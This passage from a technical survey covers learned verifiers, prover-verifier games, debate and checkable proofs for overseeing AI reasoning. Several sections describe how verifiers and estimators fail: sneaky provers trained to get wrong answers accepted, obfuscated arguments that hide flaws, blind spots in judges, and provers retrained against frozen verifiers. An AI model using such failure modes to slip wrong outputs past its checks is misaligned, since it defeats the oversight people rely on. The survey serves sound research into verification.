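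Other classes don't offer this trade-off. In the earlier example with 20 possible axioms, the learner learns at least one new axiom from each wrongful rejection, so it makes at most 20 mistakes, none of them soundness mistakes.

### The mistake tree

Balcan and colleagues find the best trade-off for any class by using a *mistake tree*, which is a plan for an adversary. Each node holds a partial trace for the learner to judge. After the learner's verdict, the adversary announces the opposite as the truth and follows the branch for that answer. A YES branch means that the learner wrongly rejected a step, and a NO branch means that it wrongly accepted one. The answers along every path from top to bottom must agree with some verifier in H, since otherwise they would violate realizability.

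Let the *soundness budget* k be the number of soundness mistakes the learner may make. A tree is (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k NO branches contains at least m branches. The *soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension* of H at budget k is the largest m for which such a tree exists. Littlestone's original 1988 dimension counts all mistakes equally.

In a small example, four verifiers each reject a different one of the traces a, b, c and d. The adversary's tree has questions about a, b and c, in that order, continuing after each YES and stopping after any NO. The only path without a NO has three branches, so the dimension at budget 0 is at least 3. At budget 1, the path that stops after a NO at a also counts, and it has only one branch.

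With budget k and dimension m, some learner always makes at most k soundness mistakes and at most m mistakes overall, and an adversary can force m mistakes on any deterministic learner that stays within the budget. Before each verdict, the optimal learner computes how hard the remaining problem would be if rejecting were wrong, and how hard it would be if accepting were wrong, which would use one unit of the budget. It then chooses the verdict that would leave the easier problem if it were wrong. Computing these dimensions may be impractical, and the paper leaves efficient algorithms as an open problem.

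For a finite class of n verifiers, counting paths limits the dimension. In a (k, m)-difficult tree, each way of placing at most k NOs among m answers needs a verifier of its own. So does each path that stops at its (k+1)th NO within the first m answers. Adding these up gives

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k+1) ≤ n,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of m. The argument follows Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. For a million verifiers it gives these limits.

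| Soundness budget | Most mistakes in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

A particular class can do far better than the figure in its row, as the million single-trace rejectors do at budget 1. Classes also differ in how quickly total mistakes fall as more soundness mistakes are allowed. If each of 20 steps has its own rule, and each rule rejects one of 1,000 possible entries, perfect soundness can require 19,980 mistakes. Each soundness mistake allowed, up to 20, then reduces the total by exactly 998.

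In one infinite class, the verifiers correspond to directions in d-dimensional space. With a budget of d − 1, the learner can keep its total mistakes to at most d − 1, but with any smaller budget an adversary can force mistakes forever. A developer who picked a budget without knowing the class could easily set it too low to limit the number of mistakes.

### Making a weak prover reliable

Suppose a prover gets each step right with probability 1/2, given that all earlier steps are right. It then writes a fully correct 20-step trace with probability 2^−20, or about once in a million attempts.

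With a perfect verifier checking every step, the prover can discard a bad step and try again without losing the earlier ones. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and each try at a step succeeds half the time. If the prover gets 12 tries per step, the chance of getting stuck anywhere is at most 20 × 2^−12, about 0.5%. On average it needs two tries per step, so 40 in all. The same method works with several provers if at least one is good enough at each step. One might handle the calculus in a proof and another the induction, and together they could solve problems that neither solves alone.

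The oracle must also judge progress here, because a valid step that makes no progress could leave the prover with too few steps to finish.

A learned verifier makes errors, and these accumulate over a trace. If it accepts every correct step and 1% of faulty ones, then with the prover above, about 1% of accepted steps are faulty and 18% of finished traces contain a fault. If the prover gets only one step in ten right, 82% of finished traces contain a fault.

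Balcan and colleagues therefore bound errors over the whole exchange between prover and verifier. Their procedure draws problems from a fixed distribution and lets the prover work on each with the current verifier. The oracle then checks the verifier's verdicts, and the verifier updates if any are wrong. Each update produces a new candidate verifier. The developer tests the candidates on fresh problems and keeps one that performs well, which then runs without the oracle. If the prover produces no acceptable step in the allotted tries, the system outputs "I don't know".

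Let M_s and M_c be the learner's limits on soundness and completeness mistakes, and let ε be an error level that the developer chooses. With enough training problems, the chosen verifier has, with high probability, error rates of at most

ε_s = ε · M_s/(M_s + M_c) and ε_c = ε · M_c/(M_s + M_c).

The system outputs a wrong trace with probability at most ε_s. It outputs "I don't know" with probability at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ, where γ is the share of problems on which the prover is good enough and δ allows for bad luck. The soundness rate ε_s also appears in the second bound because a wrongly accepted step can leave no correct way to continue.

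The table applies the paper's formula for the number of training problems to a million verifiers, with ε and δ at 5%. It leaves out the problems needed to test the candidates.

| Learner | Training problems | ε_s | ε_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soundness mistakes | 160 million | 0 | 5% |
| At most one soundness mistake | 226,000 | 0.0035% | 5% |
| Majority vote (up to 19 of either kind) | 6,100 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

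The option in the middle row looks like the best choice for most purposes. It cuts the bound on wrong outputs by a factor of about 700 compared with voting, and it needs far less data than perfect soundness. These are worst-case bounds, and a real class might need much less data.

### Scores that are slightly off

The verifiers discussed so far answer yes or no, but many process reward models estimate how promising a partial answer is. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in such scores grow when a system uses them to choose each step. In one of its examples, a model writes sequences of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a sequence is correct if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates sequences ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the system picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of half. A sequence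 of 1,000 letters then has about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, while chance would typically move the count by only about 16.

All of those sequences are still correct. The error distorts which correct answers appear, which matters to someone who wants varied or representative output, but it doesn't conflict with a guarantee that covers only correctness.

In their other example, which is closer to a soundness problem, the verifier's score reflects each step one step late. It is therefore useless for choosing the newest step, although it would show whether the previous one was good. Rohatgi and colleagues add *backtracking*, in which the system sometimes deletes steps it has already written. They prove that this stops a broad class of score errors from growing with the length of the answer. The procedure in *Verify to Amplify* never takes back an accepted step, so a fault that the verifier detects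 late can at best lead to the answer "I don't know". *Verify to Amplify* lists limited backtracking among its open questions.

### Why recordings of an expert can mislead

A simpler method, called *behaviour cloning*, is to record a prover working with a human expert and train the verifier to copy the expert's verdicts. But if the expert is always right, the recordings can't show what the prover does after a correct step is rejected.

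Balcan and colleagues construct a case where this matters. The prover usually draws its steps from a very long list with a single faulty step, and only rarely from a short list of n steps, a fixed share of which are faulty. But after a wrongful rejection, it proposes the long list's faulty step half the time.

A verifier trained on m recordings has probably never seen the hidden faulty step, and it has seen only a small part of the short list. It has to accept unfamiliar steps from the long list, because nearly all of them are correct, so it will probably accept the faulty one too. When it meets an unfamiliar step from the short list, it may let a fault through by accepting it, but if it wrongly rejects the step, the prover proposes the hidden faulty step, which the verifier accepts.

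The cloned verifier therefore has a soundness error of order n/m unless it rejects a constant share of correct steps. In interactive training, the learner makes its own wrongful rejections, the prover reacts, and the oracle labels what comes next. This reduces the soundness error to order 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors, while wrongful rejections stay at order n/m. With a short list of 1,000 steps, the two verifiers' soundness errors differ by a factor of roughly 1,000.

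The prover in this proof is contrived, and nobody has shown that language models react this badly to wrongful rejections. Balcan and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that cloning can match interactive training, under suitable assumptions, when all errors count equally. Cloning is at a disadvantage when soundness errors are counted separately, as they should be for a verifier.

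### An expert who sees only part of the record

All these limits assume an oracle that finds the first fault in every trace, including those the learner rejected. For the middle row of the last table, an expert acting as this oracle might have to judge about 4.5 million steps, even if they read only finished traces of 20 steps.

In practice, people may check only the traces that the verifier accepts. Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, because one learns whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. A learner with no soundness budget cannot learn from this feedback. It accepts a trace only when all remaining verifiers do, so it gets no new information from the expert's answers and keeps rejecting the same correct traces.

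A learner that may make soundness mistakes can still do well on some classes of verifiers. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the learner gets feedback only on traces it accepts, the unavoidable number of mistakes over T rounds stays constant, grows like √T, or grows like T, depending on the class. For the million verifiers that each reject a single trace, the number stays at one, because the learner accepts everything until that mistake and so misses no feedback. If each verifier instead accepts a single trace out of infinitely many, one mistake is still enough with full feedback, but the number grows like √T with this limited feedback.

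Realizability is at least as doubtful here as for fixed data, and Balcan and colleagues leave open what happens without it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) bounds the number of mistakes in apple tasting when the best member of the class errs k times. In the classes where mistakes grow like √T, a randomized learner can keep them to about k + √T, while a deterministic one may make about √(kT). With 10,000 traces and k = 100, that is roughly 200 against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. An adversary can work out a deterministic learner's verdicts in advance, so fresh randomness helps here much as it does in Freivalds' check.

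### When the mistakes fall

A limit of one soundness mistake doesn't restrict when that mistake can happen. The learner with a million rejectors could accept 900,000 correct traces in a row and then accept a faulty one, possibly for the claim that mattered most. A long clean record is no sign that the danger has passed, because the learner can still make its one allowed mistake.

The limit also holds only while the verifier keeps learning. *Verify to Amplify* freezes the verifier before use, so its error rates apply to the prover and the distribution of problems used in training. If someone later trains the prover against the frozen verifier, the 0.0035% figure and the limit of one mistake no longer apply.

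Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that most guarantees of this kind assume every mistake can be repaired. They multiply the chances of avoiding disaster in each round instead of averaging the losses. A 0.1% risk per round gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) likewise requires the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average, to approach zero.

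Plaut and colleagues let the learner consult a mentor. They show that, in general, any learner either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online-learning sense, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In the 2025 paper, the learner follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones.

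A verifier could do the same by sending a step to an expert whenever the remaining candidates disagree. Under realizability, it would then never accept a faulty step or reject a correct one. With the million single-trace rejectors, though, it might have to send 999,999 steps to the expert.

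## Training provers and verifiers against each other

An online learner improves only when it makes a mistake and an expert corrects it. Developers can instead look for a verifier's mistakes before it is in use. They train a prover to fool the verifier, retrain the verifier on the arguments that fooled it, and repeat. If the prover stops succeeding, the verifier may have become sound, or it may still have errors that the prover no longer finds.

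### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. The prover reads a claim x and sends a message z. The verifier reads both and outputs v(x, z), the probability that it gives to the claim being true. Training minimises two average losses:

- verifier's loss = −E[log of the probability given to the correct verdict]
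- prover's loss = −E[log v(x, z)]

Training rewards the verifier for judging claims correctly and the prover whenever the verifier leans towards "true", so their rewards align on true claims and conflict on false ones.

In one experiment, the claim is that an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the spot that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects the claim. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover never learned to check this carefully and were easy to deceive.

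The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits first, knowing that the follower will give its best reply, and neither can do better. If the prover leads, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages, because neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier leads, it has to find a rule that still works against the prover's best reply, which is close to what soundness requires.

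Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does, and before seeing the claim, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. The theorem assumes that some available verifier is deterministic and never makes a mistake, which is the realizability assumption again.

### When an equilibrium is a proof system

Hammond and Adam-Day dropped the assumption of a perfect verifier. They call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. They state that a verifier-first equilibrium in the game of Anil and colleagues is then neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

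A valid proof system need not be an equilibrium, because the prover may still be able to gain by changing its messages. In the paper's example, the prover gets each of two false claims accepted with probability 3/8, but it could raise one of these probabilities to 5/8. The system is therefore not an equilibrium, though it is valid even against the better prover.

Their example for the other half doesn't work as printed, because it doesn't account for a message that all of the verifier's rules accept. But the underlying problem is real, as an invented case without messages shows. The verifier can mix three rules at random. Rule 1 accepts claims A and C, rule 2 accepts A and D, and rule 3 accepts only B.

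| Claim | How common | Accepted under a valid mix | Accepted under the mix with the lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| B (true) | 2% | 50% | 13% |
| C (false) | 24% | 25% | 43% |
| D (false) | 24% | 25% | 43% |

The valid mix uses rule 3 half the time and each of the other two rules a quarter of the time. It accepts every true claim more often than any false one, so repeated runs with fresh randomness can distinguish them. The average loss is lowest when the verifier does poorly on the rare claim B, accepting it less often than the false claims. Its two errors then add up to 1.30.

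Hammond and Adam-Day therefore proposed a game with worst-case losses and several rounds of messages. Let ε_c be the largest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, and ε_s the largest probability that it accepts a false one, given the current prover.

- verifier's loss = ε_c + ε_s
- prover's loss = ε_c − ε_s

They prove that if a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game. The extra rounds also matter because one-message proofs with no soundness error can cover only claims in NP, probably a far smaller class than a conversation with some error can cover.

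The equilibrium is only approximate, and the proof sets the tolerance so that any total error below 1 qualifies. A verifier with a total error of 0.95 therefore qualifies just as one with 0.05 does. Repetition can shrink such errors if the verifier uses fresh randomness each time, but a deterministic verifier is valid only if it makes no mistakes.

### From the theorem to a training run

Developers cannot compute the worst loss over every possible claim, so in practice training minimises the average loss on a sample. Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which this also keeps the worst-case loss low. First, for every available strategy, the worst loss on the sample must be close to the worst loss over all claims. Second, the strategy with the lowest average loss on the sample must have a worst loss on the sample that is close to the lowest achievable.

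The first condition holds if the sample covers every region of a bounded space of claims, and the chance of an error changes only gradually from one claim to its neighbours. For the second, they assume that bad failures are never isolated. Let W be the worst loss, and suppose that at least a share φ of claims have a loss within τ of W. The average loss A is then at least φ(W − τ), which gives

W ≤ τ + A/φ.

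With an average loss of 0.1%, φ = 1% and τ = 5%, the worst loss is at most 15%. But if only one claim in a million comes that close to the worst, as when a verifier has a rare blind spot, the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless. Gradual change is also hard to assume for mathematics or code, where a single symbol can matter.

The developer can instead add an adversary that picks the claims on which the players do worst. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this game has the same equilibria as the worst-case game. However, the adversary has to be able to find those claims, which is also a hard search problem.

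Finding the equilibrium is also difficult. Gradient methods can find a *local* equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing its weights slightly. One such method updates the prover faster than the verifier and takes the prover's reaction into account, but its exact form is impractical for large networks. A local equilibrium doesn't rule out a very different prover that would fool the verifier every time. As with attacks on fixed verifiers, the developer learns only about the provers found during training.

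### An early test on buggy programs

Hammond and Adam-Day tried several such games on a practical task, deciding whether a Python program solves a stated problem. For each of 4,877 problems, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini played the verifiers, which could question the provers before deciding. They fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on the conversations in which the models had earned a reward.

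Every version of the game gave somewhat better accuracy on new problems than training the verifier alone. The gain was largest, around 11%, for the multi-round game and for a variant with two provers that can't communicate with each other.

Part of this gain may be due to a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs. Training made this worse because it kept only the conversations with correct verdicts, and few of those were acceptances. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the games' average accuracy changed little.

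To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran the trained models ten times on each test item and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most of the games did significantly better than the lone verifier, and the two-prover variant did best. But this measure misses a lot, because a verifier that is wrong 70% of the time on some program will fail all ten runs only about 3% of the time. The count also mixes false acceptances with false rejections, and it covers only the trained prover, not the best possible one.

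These models are old and fairly weak by late-2026 standards, and the researchers didn't use the more advanced training methods that their theory suggests. The experiment is early evidence that questioning a prover can help a weaker verifier, but it doesn't show that the trained verifiers are valid in the sense of the theorem.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI in 2024, with models from the GPT-4 family and school-level arithmetic problems. A single model played two provers, depending on its prompt. The *helpful* prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the *sneaky* prover for convincing solutions with a wrong answer. Each round had two stages:

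1. The researchers trained a new verifier, much smaller than the prover, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The examples came from the provers of all earlier rounds, and an answer key supplied the labels.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against that verifier, on different problems. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

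To measure robustness, they trained separate sneaky provers against each finished verifier and counted the steps until one succeeded. The number of steps generally rose over the rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

Other settings worked less well. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, and training became unstable with verifiers ten times smaller still. With a different reward for the prover, the number of steps to a successful attack fell between rounds 1 and 3, then rose again. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the two provers had developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

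They acknowledge that their attacks are far from a complete test of soundness against models of the same family. Counting steps measures the effort needed for one kind of attack. The prover also started from the same initial weights in every round, and one that kept what it had learned might have found errors sooner. Their theorem linking equilibria to soundness assumes that the prover can represent any deterministic function, but no language model can do this.

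The stronger results come from human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Over the rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the GPQA tests, describe prover-verifier games mainly as a way to train models to produce output that is easier to check.

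The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee proposed avoiding the tax by giving the two jobs to different models. They first train a *solver* only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, learns to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the correct answer, tries to write convincing arguments for wrong ones.

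They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested them on 1,024 school-level arithmetic problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover lost far more accuracy in this experiment than in the original one. Kim and Lee suggest that this may be because it had no space to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

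The separation does not make the verifier sound. The solver is wrong on 43% of the problems. On those problems, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, and the user depends on the verifier to reject it. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first. This suggests that the verifier became more robust, but two rounds are little evidence.

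### Prover-estimator debate

In these games the verifier has to judge a whole argument. In debate, a second model finds the weak point, so a human judge needs to examine only one small claim. Debate fails if a dishonest prover can hide the flaw where nobody can find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose a prover claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The prover and its opponent can both quickly test that the number isn't prime, so at least one subclaim must be false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to say which, and no efficient method is known for that. If the opponent must name the false subclaim to win, it will usually lose.

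Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replaced the opponent with an *estimator*, which only has to say how likely each subclaim is. After the prover has answered the question and the estimator has given a probability for the main claim, each round goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
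2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the current claim.
3. The prover gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

At the bottom level, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities. The prover's gains are the estimator's losses.

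In the example, suppose that exactly one range contains a factor and neither model can do better than guess which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, while assigning zero probability to all of them being true together. If the prover bets that one of the 90% probabilities is too low, and a judge then decides whether that subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

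The drawback is that an estimator can also resist an honest argument by slightly doubting many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Several studies would have to be wrong at once to overturn the claim, and ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100.

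For a debate with d levels, the main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If a prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator grows.

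Soundness doesn't require stability, so instability doesn't help a dishonest prover, though it may cause a correct argument to fail. The definition of stability in the 2025 version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

This soundness is weaker than the classical kind. The bound is an average over questions, so the prover may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. The estimator is also chosen to suit a given prover, whereas a classical verifier is fixed in advance and has to withstand every prover. If the prover keeps learning while the estimator stays the same, the bound no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

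Honesty may also earn only slightly more reward than dishonesty. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can earn at least 1/256. One that is right 90% of the time can be limited to 0.9/256 + η, which is only about 0.0004 lower even if η is negligible. Training would have to detect this difference even though single-round rewards can be hundreds of times larger than it.

The theorem also leaves open how to train the estimator. It proves that a small enough one exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs one by gradient descent, but each step needs the true answers to the subclaims, which would take exponential computing power to obtain.

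### When language models played the game

Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate with trained language models in *When Debate Fails*. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages several thousand words long. Both players started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in others. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to make its probabilities match the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover in every fifth iteration.

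Neither player learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

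Guan and Hou compare these results with what the theory assumes. The estimator was poorly calibrated, the arguments were not stable, the players did not give best replies to each other, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically produce a signal that models can learn from, but say this doesn't refute the theory.

That seems right, since models that don't meet a theorem's conditions can't refute it. The results do count against this way of training small models. The evidence doesn't support Guan and Hou's further claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, and they themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Their summary also says that the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed and usually lost.

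The experiment didn't test the protocol's main purpose either, because the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. A better test would first train an estimator until its probabilities are reliable, as Guan and Hou suggest, and then train a capable prover to hide flaws from it. If the prover still gained from wrong answers no matter how long the estimator was trained, the theorem would remain true, but we would have good reason to doubt that training can produce the estimator it guarantees.

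## Guarantees that rest on a check that is not learned

Nobody has shown that training a prover and a verifier against each other makes the verifier sound. For some claims, a developer can avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a check that needs no training, such as Freivalds' check or a formal proof checker, even if learned models do everything else.

This works because soundness covers every prover. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers, a reward model picks the most promising one, a second language model turns it into a proof, and a fixed check with soundness error s decides whether to accept it. Everything before the check serves to produce a claim and an argument, so together it counts as one prover. The bound s applies to that prover no matter how badly its parts work, even if one of them contains a backdoor. Errors in the learned parts can still reduce completeness. If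 the reward model throws away all the correct answers, the check will probably reject whatever it receives, and the user gets no answer.

The guarantee holds only if the learned parts can reject answers that pass the check but can't accept answers that fail it. If the system also accepts failed answers that a language-model judge approves, the guarantee depends on the judge's errors too. Retries also raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer when s is above zero. If a thousand wrong answers each face a fresh check with s = 0.0001%, the chance that at least one is accepted is up to 0.1%.

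### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, an earlier version of their paper on worst-case and average-case guarantees, worked out this design for a model that computes a function. The model reads an input x, gives an output y, and then answers questions from a hand-written verifier V. V has soundness error s and always accepts a correct output from an honest prover. The model is *β-Self-Proving* if

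Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model] ≥ β,

where x comes from a fixed distribution and y from the model. Only β is an average, while s holds for every input. It also follows that the model is correct on at least a share β − s of inputs.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, x₀ and x₁. The model sends its answer y with two more integers, z₀ and z₁, as the proof. The verifier V accepts if y divides both inputs and y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and z₀ = 1, z₁ = −1 proves it. An answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 divides both inputs, but it has no proof because 212z₀ + 159z₁ is always a multiple of 53. In general, the greatest common divisor divides z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, so a positive y that passes can't be smaller than it. Since y is itself a common divisor, it can't be larger either, so the soundness error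 is 0.

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In one, *Transcript Learning*, the model learns to imitate the prover in exchanges that V accepted. The developer can collect such exchanges by running an honest prover, if an efficient one exists, or by working backwards from a proof to a problem. For example, a proof that p is prime might need the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find. The developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. A model trained on such problems may learn quirks of how the developer built them.

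Each update in Transcript Learning raises the probability that the model matches a recorded exchange exactly. That probability is a lower bound on the probability that V accepts, since V might also accept other proofs. Amit and colleagues prove that the method reaches any target β that the model can represent with a margin, using a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length. Their proof assumes that the matching probability is a concave function of the weights, which is not true of neural networks in general.

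*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* needs no recorded exchanges. The model answers and tries to prove its answer, and training makes that attempt more likely if V accepts it. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the acceptance probability. The model can learn only if some of its attempts already succeed, so Transcript Learning usually comes first. The method applies the same idea as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but with a sound verifier. When s = 0, wrong answers never earn a reward, so the model can't learn to exploit V's errors.

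The model in the experiment had 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

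In the last row, the model wrote out some steps of the calculation before its proof. V never reads these steps, so they can't affect soundness.

The second row shows how much completeness can be lost. V rejected 39.7% of that model's answers, and about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. A user therefore learns almost nothing about an answer from its rejection, although an accepted answer is certain to be correct. With intermediate steps, V rejected only 2.6% of correct answers.

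The verifier feedback run took over a month on one graphics processor. The paper gives conflicting figures for the starting model (40%, 48% and 60%), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Nobody needs a neural network for this task, because a classical algorithm finds the greatest common divisor and its proof almost instantly. Each new function needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model.

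### Accumulating evidence from small checks

Many claims are too long for a person to check all at once but can be split into small parts that are easy to check. Zhang and colleagues, whose GPQA experiments with pairs of language models used no fixed check, also designed a protocol for such claims. A person asks a language model for details of a claim and checks them. Each check has a *false-pass bound* q, meaning that a false claim passes with probability at most q, regardless of the model's answers or what happened in earlier rounds.

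1. The evidence M starts at 1.
2. If the claim passes a check, M is multiplied by 1/q. If it fails, the review ends in rejection.
3. The reviewer accepts once M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim.
4. If the reviewer runs out of time first, the review also ends in rejection.

Suppose the evidence for a false claim has reached M. After the next check, it is M/q with probability at most q, and otherwise 0. Its expected value is therefore at most q · M/q = M, so on average the evidence for a false claim never grows. It starts at 1, so its expected value when the review ends is at most 1. A false claim therefore reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, since otherwise that expected value would be above 1. The argument doesn't require the checks to be independent, and the reviewer can stop at any time.

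Suppose an organiser wants to check that a conference schedule produced by a language model has no conflicts. The organiser lists ten requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so it passes each check with probability at most q = 0.9. With δ = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 1/δ = 20. It is 1/0.9^28 ≈ 19.1 after 28 passed checks and about 21.2 after 29, so the organiser needs 29.

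| Check | False-pass bound | Passes needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check of a matrix product | 0.5 | 5 |
| One of 10 requirements, at random | 0.9 | 29 |
| One of 100 requirements, at random | 0.99 | 299 |

The organiser would do better to check each of the ten requirements once, which leaves no doubt. Random checks save work only when a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks, as a wrong matrix product does. Some proofs can be rewritten to have this property. The *PCP theorem* in complexity theory shows how to encode a proof so that a verifier has a fair chance of catching a false claim by reading three randomly chosen bits.

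People also make mistakes when checking. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the false-pass bound becomes 1 − c(1 − q). For the ten requirements and c = 0.99, this is 0.901, and 29 passes are still enough. But a mistake by the reviewer in any of the 29 rounds can now cause a true claim to be rejected. Even if the language model always supplies the right records, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is only 0.99^29, or about 75%. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs 32 passes and the guaranteed chance falls to 3%.

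A reviewer may want to follow up on something suspicious instead of drawing a question at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round uses a random draw with a fixed probability λ and the language model can't tell which kind of question it is answering. The false-pass bound for this schedule is 1 − λ/10. If half the questions are follow-ups, the bound rises to 0.95 and the organiser needs 59 passes. Follow-ups may well find a conflict sooner, but they don't count as extra evidence because nobody has proved how often they find one.

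### Why a measured error rate cannot replace the bound

If a language-model judge does the checks, its measured false-acceptance rate may not be a safe value for q. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of false claims in a large test. With q = 0.1, each pass would multiply the evidence by ten, so two passes would seem to be enough for δ = 0.05.

But if the judge has a blind spot, further passes add no evidence. For example, if the judge always accepts a particular 10% of false claims and always rejects the rest, the protocol will accept that 10%, twice the promised rate, no matter how many passes it requires.

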